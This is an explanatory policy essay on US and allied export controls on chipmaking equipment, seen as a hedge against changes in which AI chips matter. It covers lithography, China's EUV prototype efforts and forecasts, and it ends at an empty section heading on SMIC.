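# Controls on chipmaking equipment as a hedge against changes in which AI chips matter

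## How chipmaking equipment is controlled and why this is called a hedge

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, and firms in a handful of countries make the machines that produce the most advanced ones. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its export controls to hold back China's progress in such chips. These controls require a government licence before certain goods or services go abroad. One group covers finished AI chips, above all the accelerators (chips built to run AI calculations) of the American company Nvidia. Another covers chipmaking equipment, meaning the machines, spare parts, software and expert help that a chip factory, or fab, needs to keep working. The Netherlands and Japan, where the other leading toolmakers are based, have adopted equipment controls too.

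Supporters of the equipment controls tend to rate them above the chip controls, partly because they look like a hedge. Nobody knows which AI chip will matter most in five years, but a fab will have to make it, and every candidate needs much the same tools. A country without those tools would therefore go without the chip, even if no official had predicted its importance. This argument rests on assumptions about engineering, trade and law, any of which could be wrong.

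### From bare wafer to finished chip

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and the fab builds circuits on it layer by layer. For a single layer, a deposition machine first lays down a film of metal or insulator. In the most exacting steps, it does this one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it through a patterned plate called a mask or by reflecting light off one. A developer washes away the unwanted resist. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it, usually with plasma, an ionised gas. The etching has to stop at the right depth across billions of features. Cleaning machines strip off leftover resist and stray particles, inspection machines check for defects and alignment, and the wafer goes back to deposition for the next layer.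 Between rounds, ion implanters may fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. An advanced chip takes hundreds of such steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a short guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

Lithography gets most of the public attention because it determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Immersion DUV scanners, which are one generation older, use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm and a layer of water under the lens. Even with the best scanner, a fab cannot make chips without a suitable etching machine.

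Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for these tools, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, the 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee by Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. ASML of the Netherlands sells lithography scanners and is the only seller of EUV scanners. KLA, an American firm, specialises in inspection and measurement. Two other American firms, Lam Research and Applied Materials, are strongest in etching and deposition, and Applied Materials also sells ion implanters. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines, as well as the coaters and developers that handle the resist. Nikon of Japan, which is not one of the five, also sells lithography scanners. Khan and Flynn (2020) found in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that only ASML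 and Nikon sold scanners able to make chips at 90 nm or below at scale.

Tools also account for most of what a fab costs. IAPS puts their share at 70–80% of a total of $10–20 billion, with single machines priced from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner. McGuire uses the same percentage, and Khan and Flynn wrote of "as much as 80%". But a cheap machine with one supplier can stop a production line as surely as an expensive one, so the number of sellers is a better guide to the power of a control than the price of the equipment.

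### What the American rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricts equipment in five overlapping ways.

It restricts *items*. Certain tools need a licence to go to any buyer in China, which makes this a country-wide control, and the rules define those tools by what they can do. The lithography entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which takes in EUV. It also covers scanners at 193 nm or longer that pass two tests. One concerns the smallest feature the machine can print:

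smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Water under the lens raises it to about 1.35, so an immersion scanner comes out at 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. A good dry scanner, with an aperture of about 0.93, comes out at 52 nm. The rule's threshold is 45 nm, between the two. The other test is for overlay, the accuracy with which the machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it, and the threshold is 1.50 nm or better. Immersion scanners with looser overlay are therefore not on the China-wide list, and Chinese fabs have bought many scanners that the list does not cover.

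The entries for other tools are just as specific. One deposition entry covers machines that fill channels less than 40 nm wide with tungsten, one atomic layer at a time. One etching entry covers machines that etch through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory chips, at more than 7 microns a minute and to a depth at least ten times their width. None of these entries mentions a GPU or any other AI product.

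The Bureau also restricts buyers through its Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has been on the list since 2020. The largest recent expansion came in December 2024, when the Bureau added 140 entities and introduced controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, by the count in law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

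It restricts *end uses*, so even an ordinary tool needs a licence if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that it will help make advanced chips in China or help develop Chinese chipmaking tools.

US controls bar US citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, wherever the machines were made. McGuire reports that American firms responded by ending all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced fabs in China.

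Finally, it restricts *foreign-made goods* through foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims authority over items built abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two of these rules for chipmaking tools. One applies to tools already under China-wide control, and the other applies when the buyer is one of 16 entities marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. A foreign tool falls under these rules if it is the direct product of American technology or contains a part from a plant that uses American tools. Nearly every modern machine contains a chip, and the Bureau presumes that every chip has passed through at least one American tool, so on paper the rules cover almost every foreign chipmaking tool. In practice, they exempt exports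 from 33 allied countries by McGuire's count, including the Netherlands and Japan.

An example shows how the five interact. Suppose an American firm sells a cleaning machine that is not on any China-wide list. A Chinese fab that makes simple 40 nm chips can generally buy it. SMIC's most advanced fab cannot, because of the chips it makes and because it is on the Entity List, and American engineers may not repair a machine already installed there. If a Japanese firm ships a comparable machine from Japan, the American exemption applies, so only Japanese law can stop the sale.

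### What counts as an advanced chip

The end-use controls and the limits on US persons both depend on the definition of an "advanced" chip. McGuire summarised it for Congress as logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nm or better, DRAM (working memory) with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and NAND (storage memory) with 144 or more layers. A half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines. Node names such as "14 nm" no longer correspond to the size of any one feature on the chip, so the rules also count a logic chip as advanced if it uses non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface.

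McGuire's NAND figure does not match the regulation, which has set the threshold at 128 layers since October 2022. A separate regulation on CHIPS Act subsidies, in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), also treats NAND with fewer than 128 layers as a legacy product.

His DRAM figure is the original one. In December 2024 the Bureau replaced "18 nm half-pitch" with physical measurements from an industry roadmap: a memory cell of 0.00194 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Within weeks it concluded that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and that the 18 nm memory made in real fabs was less dense, so the new definition had missed some fabs. In January 2025 it changed the thresholds to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre to cover them, and confirmed that any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon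 vias also counts as advanced. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, reportedly recalculated its chip features to come in under the 2022 threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

An equipment control based on end use covers only the chips on its list, so officials have to revise the list when the important chip changes. Country-wide controls on items come closer to an ideal hedge because they apply to the machine itself, regardless of the buyer's stated plans.

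### The comparison with limits on finished chips

To limit finished chips, the Bureau first scores each one by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rated its A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the control threshold of 4,800. A second measure divides the score by the chip's area, which stops designers from avoiding the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

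Nvidia's products for China show how a chipmaker and its regulator respond to such a threshold. Under the October 2022 rule, whether a chip was controlled also depended on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions of its A100 and H100 in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau changed its criteria, and the new ones covered both chips. In November Nvidia announced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores and plenty of fast memory. The Bureau required a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

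Making an A800 requires the same tools as making an A100, and making an H800 or H20 requires the same tools as making an H100. A fab-level control would therefore not have distinguished between chips in the same family. The tools did change between families, because TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the H100 on a newer process than the A100. The example therefore shows only that a redesign within one generation doesn't change which tools are needed.

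*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) was an early and blunt criticism of the chip limits. It examined Hunyuan-Large, an openly released language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s, according to the model's documentation. The training code supported this, because it called a communications library that runs only on Nvidia hardware, used a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and switched on a form of direct memory transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. That narrowed the candidates to a few modern products, although the code alone could not separate an H20 from an H100. Tencent had made up for the weaker chip with software. It used low-precision arithmetic, a method of splitting the model across many machines, and a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each input. The H20 also had 96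 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's usual 80, which helps when a model is too large for one chip.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that performance thresholds were "deeply flawed", and supporters of equipment controls can agree. But the researchers also criticized the whole strategy of limiting hardware, including manufacturing equipment, and expected Chinese-made accelerators to catch up eventually. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Tencent trained a good model on chips that it could legally buy and that a foreign fab had made with the full set of advanced tools. This is strong evidence against the threshold the Bureau set in 2023, but much weaker evidence against denying China the means to make such chips.

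The chip limits also cover many kinds of chip. The January 2025 rule applies its score to GPUs, Google's tensor processing units, in-memory processors, programmable chips and several other kinds, so a change of architecture does not by itself free a chip from control. But the score is based on peak arithmetic, which does not capture memory capacity or memory speed, and the H20 was good at both. On this view, the advantage of equipment controls is that officials need not guess which property of a chip will matter.

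### Who argues what

Three texts make the case for equipment controls at some length. None of them argues from changes in chip design.

Khan and Flynn based their case for controls on the tools' position upstream of everything else. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the tool market, and China made about 2% of the world's tools. They wrote that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced fabs without imported tools. They estimated that strict controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when adjusted for quality. Unlike current policy, their plan called for the allies to go on selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese fabs would have to compete with imported chips. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre whose data they used, makes the same argument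 about the tools' upstream position in its own summary.

McGuire, testifying five years later, also starts from where tools sit in the technology stack, calling them its foundation. He adds that the United States can deny China AI chips only as long as China cannot make its own, so the chip controls depend on the equipment controls.

Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that chipmaking machines "matter more" than chips because a country's capacity to manufacture lasts longer. Chips, including smuggled ones, wear out or become obsolete and need replacing every few years. Egan and Nie make this argument in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a Center for a New American Security commentary that supports a pending bill to tighten the controls.

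The closest thing to an argument based on changing hardware is a footnote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether governments could regulate AI through the computing power it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues thought new kinds of hardware probably would not undermine this approach. They expected that semiconductors would likely continue to power computers and that brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips would likely still need the silicon supply chain in the short term. They considered quantum machines distant and badly suited to training AI, and optical computing mostly speculative. They were defending the regulation of computing power in general, and the footnote does not discuss equipment controls.

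So the hedge argument combines the claim that AI hardware will continue to be made in silicon fabs with the claim that a few allied firms control what goes into those fabs. None of these sources makes and defends the combined argument, which is a reason to spell out what it assumes.

### Five premises

1. **Useful AI chips share a set of tools.** Processors and memory both go through deposition, lithography, etching, cleaning and inspection. The overlap is large but incomplete. A machine that drills vias for stacked memory does little for a processor's transistors, and leading-edge logic relies on EUV more heavily than memory does. The hedge is therefore as wide as the list of controlled tools, and no wider.

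2. **A few allied firms sell them.** This is the best supported of the five. The market shares above have held up from 2020 to 2025, and McGuire adds that the advanced machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on components that only American firms make.

3. **Governments can deny both sales and support.** They have the legal means, as the five forms of control show. Whether they use them is another matter. In 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of equipment to China, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion, by McGuire's figures. When he testified, allied technicians were still working inside advanced Chinese fabs.

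4. **China cannot replace the tools in time.** Chinese toolmakers held 14% of their home market in 2023, and McGuire judged that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably manage no better than 90 nm, a process from 2004. The controls may themselves speed up replacement. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, have published both sides of that dispute. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* holds that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* answers that replacing foreign suppliers was official policy by 2015, three years before the new era of controls began. Both can be right, since a government may want something for years and pursue it harder once it has no choice.

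5. **Computing power goes on mattering.** Gupta and colleagues doubt this, at least as a basis for policy. Sastry and colleagues offer a useful distinction. Better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed to reach any *fixed* level of ability, while the amount needed to reach the *frontier* has kept rising. Equipment controls can thus help to preserve a lead, but they cannot keep a given ability out of reach for good.

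Most of these can fail partially. If some tools get past the controls, Chinese output rises but doesn't match TSMC's, and if Chinese firms master etching before lithography, the control on scanners still constrains them. The exception is a change that removes all need for the controlled tools.

### Three kinds of shift

How well the hedge works depends on what replaces today's chips.

The smallest change is from one accelerator design to another, such as from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's tensor processing units or to a chip built for a single AI model. All of these are logic chips, and the competitive ones are made in the same few advanced fabs, so equipment controls cover a new design without amendment. The hedge is strongest against this kind of change but also least needed, because the limits on finished chips already apply to many architectures.

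The hedge is harder to maintain when the scarce component changes. An accelerator package includes a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and the base that connects them. If processors become plentiful and memory runs short, control over processors loses much of its value. Many tools are used to make both, but some that matter for stacked memory are different, so the hedge covers this shift only if officials keep the equipment list up to date. The Bureau added a control on HBM itself only in December 2024, more than two years after its first broad rules, in the same package that extended the equipment list.

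The third possibility is a move to hardware or methods that need no leading-edge fab. Optical computing might be one. The Congressional Research Service mentions a less exotic route, which is to package many older-generation chips together so that they do the work of a newer one. Better software also makes older chips more useful. CSET regards older chips as ineffective substitutes for advanced ones, and in terms of cost and electricity that has generally been true. But if that changed, controls aimed at advanced production would no longer restrict the hardware that matters. The only remedy within the same approach is to restrict older tools as well. McGuire proposes a country-wide ban on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs and most fabs at 90 nm or below use. His aim is to close loopholes and slow China's growth in ordinary chips. The ban would also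 widen the hedge to cover many older chips, but it would cut the toolmakers off from much of a market that supplies about 40% of their revenue.

### Why equipment controls act slowly

A ban on chip exports takes effect when the shipments stop, but a ban on chipmaking tools leaves installed machines running and only prevents new production lines.

Suppose a country has 400,000 accelerators, each lasting four years, so 100,000 retire every year. It imports 80,000 a year and makes 20,000, which keeps the total level. If its suppliers ban chip exports, the stock falls to 320,000 after one year and to 80,000 after four, the most that home production can sustain. If they ban only tools, the stock stays at 400,000. But suppose that, with foreign tools, the country could have raised its own output to 100,000 a year. Within four years of reaching that rate, it would have 400,000 accelerators again,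 and the chip ban would have reduced the stock only temporarily. A tool ban prevents this recovery by keeping home production at 20,000 a year. Egan and Nie call for both controls because a chip ban limits what China can buy today and a tool ban limits what it can make for years to come.

Khan and Flynn expected China's imported machines to reach the end of their lives only gradually, which is one reason for the delay. Another is that buyers stock up when they see a control coming. According to McGuire, Chinese purchases of ASML's immersion scanners rose from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 90 in 2024, or 70% of the company's worldwide sales of such machines. These scanners can keep printing wafers after sales stop. A government that waits until a new chip proves important before restricting the tools will find many of them already installed, so this kind of hedge has to be in place years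 before it is needed.

This also makes the results hard to interpret. IAPS expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do, and credits the equipment controls. The controls very probably contributed, but China was well behind before 2022, and the machines it bought in 2023 and 2024 have had little time to affect its output. One year's figure is therefore not enough to separate the effect of the controls from the earlier gap.

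Ending servicing could make equipment controls take effect sooner. Lithography scanners need constant calibration and spare parts, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. He expects China's existing advanced production to decline if the allies withdraw that help, but thinks its 7 nm lines may otherwise keep running for the foreseeable future.

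## The ban on EUV machines and China's attempt to build one

China has no commercial EUV machines that it could keep using under a ban. ASML has never sold one to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Because ASML is also the world's only seller, EUV should be the strongest case for using equipment controls as a hedge. If the controls fail even here, that would be strong evidence against the hedge argument, but success would be weaker evidence for it because few other tools have only one maker.

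### From tin droplet to wafer

An EUV scanner makes its own light by firing microscopic drops of molten tin through a vacuum chamber and hitting them with a carbon dioxide laser 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which emits light at 13.5 nm. Tin plasma emits more efficiently at this wavelength than the alternatives, according to TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese article on the EUV supply chain. But tin also settles on the curved collector mirror that gathers the light, so fabs have to replace the mirror regularly.

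After the collector, mirrors direct the light, because glass and even air absorb EUV. The mirrors are stacks of alternating molybdenum and silicon films. One set, the illuminator, shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask, which is also a mirror and carries the circuit pattern. Another set shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. The stage under the wafer holds its position to within a nanometre and checks it 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

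A very good EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light. If the light bounces 11 times, including once off the mask, about 2% of it (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. A dim source therefore means long exposures and few wafers an hour.

### What the shorter wavelength buys

The American rule on scanners uses a special case of the standard formula for the finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure:

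smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k₁ depends on how much detail the fab can extract by tuning the illumination, the mask and the resist. Physics sets a floor of 0.25, which is the value in the rule, but working fabs do slightly worse. Typical figures give:

- immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in immersion scanners, but the pattern is only three times finer because EUV mirrors have a much smaller aperture than immersion lenses. ASML's newest scanners raise the aperture to 0.55, which allows patterns as fine as about 8 nm. A fab without EUV can still make patterns finer than 40 nm by splitting one layer into several exposures, as SMIC does, but this takes longer and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

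### The sale that the Netherlands stopped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. The Trump administration wanted to stop the delivery but had no clear way to do so alone. American law then covered a foreign-made machine sold to China if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and the scanner reportedly fell below that threshold.

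So American officials pressed their Dutch counterparts over several rounds of talks and raised the matter again when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. The export licence had expired a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it. It needed no new law to refuse, because EUV scanners were already on the list of dual-use goods that need a licence to leave the European Union.

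The timing of the EUV ban is the best evidence it offers for the hedge argument. When officials stopped the sale in 2019, none of the leading AI accelerators depended on EUV. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was made on a 7 nm process that used only DUV scanners. The H100, which did need EUV, arrived in 2022. Officials made it much harder for China to produce an H100 without having to foresee that chip.

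### One ban, many chip designs

TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, and most competitive accelerators since then have used that process generation or a later one. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs on 5 nm-class processes and the newer Rubin GPUs at 3 nm. Amazon's Trainium2 is a 5 nm chip, and its Trainium3 is a 3 nm chip. Google rarely names the process used for its tensor processing units (TPUs), but analysts place the recent ones in the same two generations.

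A GPU has thousands of small programmable cores, while TPUs and Trainium chips pass numbers through large grids of multipliers. Cerebras, an American company, turns an entire wafer into one processor, which TSMC also makes at 5 nm. A Chinese firm would need EUV or a substitute to match any of these chips, so the ban works on processors almost regardless of their design.

The ban on EUV machines does not stop China from making accelerators. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips without EUV, and the A100 was a powerful accelerator made without it. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment of Chinese lithography claims, holds that the most advanced AI systems are possible only because of EUV, which is fair as a description of the leading chips. The ban limits how many transistors a Chinese processor can hold and makes it waste more electricity, whether it is a GPU or a TPU.

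### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The report relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. The two people said former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's scanners. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

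The machine generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor because the team had failed to build one as compact as ASML's and made it many times larger to get more power. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got the light into the machine's optical system, though the optics still needed much refinement.

The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. The prototype also contained restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources; Nikon declined to comment and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who reassembled a component successfully got a bonus.

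The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Neither date is for mass production, which can come many years after a working prototype. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and its machines produced their first commercial chips in 2019.

Public evidence of progress since then is thin. According to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the chairmen of several Chinese chip companies wrote in February 2026 that China had made breakthroughs in the laser, the wafer stage and the optics, but had to solve the problem of combining them during its current five-year plan. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the Chinese effort as a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer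 business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

### How bright the Chinese sources are

The most visible advance of autumn 2026 was a prototype EUV light source shown by Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024. It has more than 15 watts of output and 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Like ASML's source, it fires a laser at tin.

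ASML began volume production in 2018 with 250 W light sources, enough for 125 wafers an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. Its sources have since reached roughly 600 W. In February 2026, van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* reported a successful demonstration at 1,000 W, with a projected 400–500 wafers an hour eventually. A figure of about 100 W has circulated for the strongest Chinese source, which would be a sixth of ASML's 600 W, but Langdao's specification is easier to trace.

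Langdao does not state where along the light's path it measured the 15 W. If it measured next to the plasma, some of that light would be lost at the collector before reaching the scanner, whereas ASML's figures are for light ready to enter the scanner. If the full 15 W reached the scanner, and throughput scaled in proportion to power from ASML's 2018 machine, it would be enough to expose 7 or 8 wafers an hour.

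Another useful measure is conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that comes out as usable EUV light. A team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics reached 3.42%, against about 5.5% for commercial sources. The team used solid-state lasers instead of ASML's carbon dioxide lasers, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Matching ASML's light output at that efficiency would take about 1.6 times as much laser power (5.5 ÷ 3.42). That is a manageable disadvantage because solid-state lasers are compact and use electricity efficiently, but running them at full production power for months is a harder problem.

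Other Chinese groups are trying to do without the laser. Researchers in Harbin vaporise tin between electrodes and use a high-voltage discharge to turn it into plasma, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. Reports in March 2025 said that a machine using this method would enter trial production that autumn. That forecast looks badly premature given James' description from nearly a year after that date. A Tsinghua University project would get EUV light from electrons in a particle accelerator. The project has reportedly received funding for a test site but remains at an early stage.

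Two South Korean academics quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also give reasons to be wary of the announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing uses them to argue that export restrictions are futile and should be lifted. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-backed projects need results to show their funders. Ahn recalled that China had announced a DUV scanner a few years earlier, and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. But the Shenzhen team worked in secret, so a lack of announcements is not good evidence of a lack of progress either.

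### What else has to work

The light source makes up only 15–20% of an EUV scanner's value, according to two brokerage estimates that TMTPost cites. The optics account for more, and the Shenzhen prototype lags most in this area. A small error in a mirror's shape blurs the pattern, and a brighter light source doesn't fix that. Carl Zeiss of Germany makes ASML's mirrors, and each one takes months. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them, which supplies EUV optics to nobody else.

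A complete scanner also needs resist and masks, which its maker does not produce. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resist, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Even for the older DUV resists, domestic producers supply less than 1% of the Chinese market. EUV masks are also hard to make, because a flaw in the mirror layers beneath the pattern can be printed onto every chip. Japanese companies dominate the supply of blank masks and of the machines that check them at EUV wavelengths.

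The machine also has to run continuously. Langdao lists continuous operation beyond 100 hours, or just over four days, but a production fab runs around the clock all year and can't use a light source that coats its own collector with tin. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a light source would be meaningful progress if it had enough power, ran reliably and caused little contamination. He had no doubt that China could eventually do this.

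ASML found the remaining faults in its EUV scanners by running real wafers with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, all of which depended on its success. China's chipmakers have less experience at the leading edge, and controls on etching, deposition and inspection machines make it harder for them to build a 5 nm line for testing a new scanner. The hedge therefore does not depend only on the EUV ban. If China built an EUV scanner that needed Japanese resist and American inspection machines, the allies could still cut off those supplies.

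### Engineers who change employer

An export ban can keep a 180-tonne scanner out of China, but it is much less effective at restricting what engineers know. The people who spoke to Reuters thought the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Some of the veterans' knowledge is explicit, such as drawings or code, but much of it is tacit. An experienced engineer may know which fault causes a particular smear on a wafer without having written it down.

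In 2019, China began aggressively recruiting semiconductor experts from abroad, offering signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) and help buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were prime targets because they had fewer professional ties to lose. The recruits included Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. ASML and Western governments have three main legal tools against this kind of transfer, and each has a large gap.

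ASML's contracts forbid former employees from disclosing confidential information. But the company points out that it cannot control where they work next, and they take their skills with them. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former staff, so the company may never learn that someone has broken an agreement. If it does, it has to enforce a Dutch contract against a person in China.

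Trade-secret law allows a company to sue over specific information. In 2019, ASML won $845 million in a case over secrets that a former engineer was accused of stealing. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents that Reuters cites, still operates in Beijing with government support. Such lawsuits can deter people who have assets in the West or want to return there. But they come after the loss, and they require proof that somebody took a protected secret, which doesn't include general experience.

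*The US-persons rule* reaches further in one respect, because it restricts the work itself. An American engineer who supports advanced chipmaking in China can break the rule without taking any documents. But it does not normally cover a Dutch or Chinese national who leaves ASML's headquarters for Shenzhen, and a green-card holder can escape it by giving up US residence. The rule is difficult to enforce even against people it covers. One of Reuters' sources described a recruit who received an identity card in a false name and recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

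The Netherlands is working on a screening requirement for staff at universities and research institutes who would have access to sensitive technology. That might stop a spy from getting in, but it would not cover a retired engineer's next job. A Dutch rule modelled on the American one would come closer to covering such jobs, but it would restrict the careers of people who have done nothing wrong and apply only within Dutch jurisdiction. ASML's own practice of showing EUV secrets only to selected employees probably does more, since it reduces what any one person can take to a new employer.

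The ban is thus weakest at keeping know-how from reaching China. In a 2021 CSET survey cited by the AI Futures Project, seven industry experts ranked skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Still, engineers from ASML could not bring all the know-how needed, because much of it belongs to people at Zeiss and at Trumpf, the German maker of the drive lasers. The prototype's troubles with optics suggest that recruiting from ASML is not enough.

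### When China might have a usable machine

Dated forecasts run from 2028 to 2044. They differ partly because they refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Official target |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Their view of the remaining work |
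| Langdao staff, in EconoTimes | Mass production of the light source alone | 2029–2031 | Company estimate |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in AI Futures Project | "Pre-commercial" scanners | 2030 | Analyst's judgement |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | Viable scanner | After about 2036 | Technical hurdles and low source power |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | Viable alternative to ASML's scanner | After about 2036 | Patents on light sources and lasers |
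| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production at 5 nm | 2037–2044 | How long ASML and its customers took |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two methods to estimate when China will reach EUV production. The first assumes that China will take as long as the whole industry did, which was 23 years from the founding of an American EUV research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. That gives 2038 if China started in 2015 and 2044 if it started in 2021. The second compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's early machines. If it resembles the demonstration tools of 2006 or 2008, China is 12 to 14 years from production, which points to 2037–2039.

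In September 2026, UBS judged from patents that China's lithography programme stood about where ASML's did in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. ASML took another 15 years to mass-produce EUV machines, so at the same pace China would do so in about 2041. This forecast agrees with the AI Futures Project's, but both assume that ASML's history is a fair guide, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in a project so secretive that its staff use false names.

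China has several advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that tin works, so it can skip the experiments with xenon that ASML went through first. It has ASML parts to copy, and the third phase of its national chip fund is looking to invest $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. The AI Futures Project thinks AI systems could also speed up software and simulation work, but is very uncertain how much. These advantages make a date in the early or middle 2030s conceivable. However, China has to develop its own equivalents of suppliers that ASML could rely on, such as Zeiss, which makes that date less likely.

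The forecasts for commercial production may also assume a higher standard than this purpose requires. A crude machine that exposed 10 wafers an hour and ran half the time would complete about 43,800 exposures a year. If a processor needs 14 EUV layers, that is enough for about 3,100 wafers. Each wafer holds about 60 of the largest processors, so even if only a quarter of them worked, the machine would yield about 47,000 a year. No commercial chipmaker would choose to compete with TSMC on those terms, but a government that wanted the chips for a few large AI projects might accept them. In that case, the date that matters is when China achieves reliable small-scale production. This could happen several years before the late 2030s, but it would still require optics that China has not demonstrated.

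## SMIC's advanced chips made with older machines

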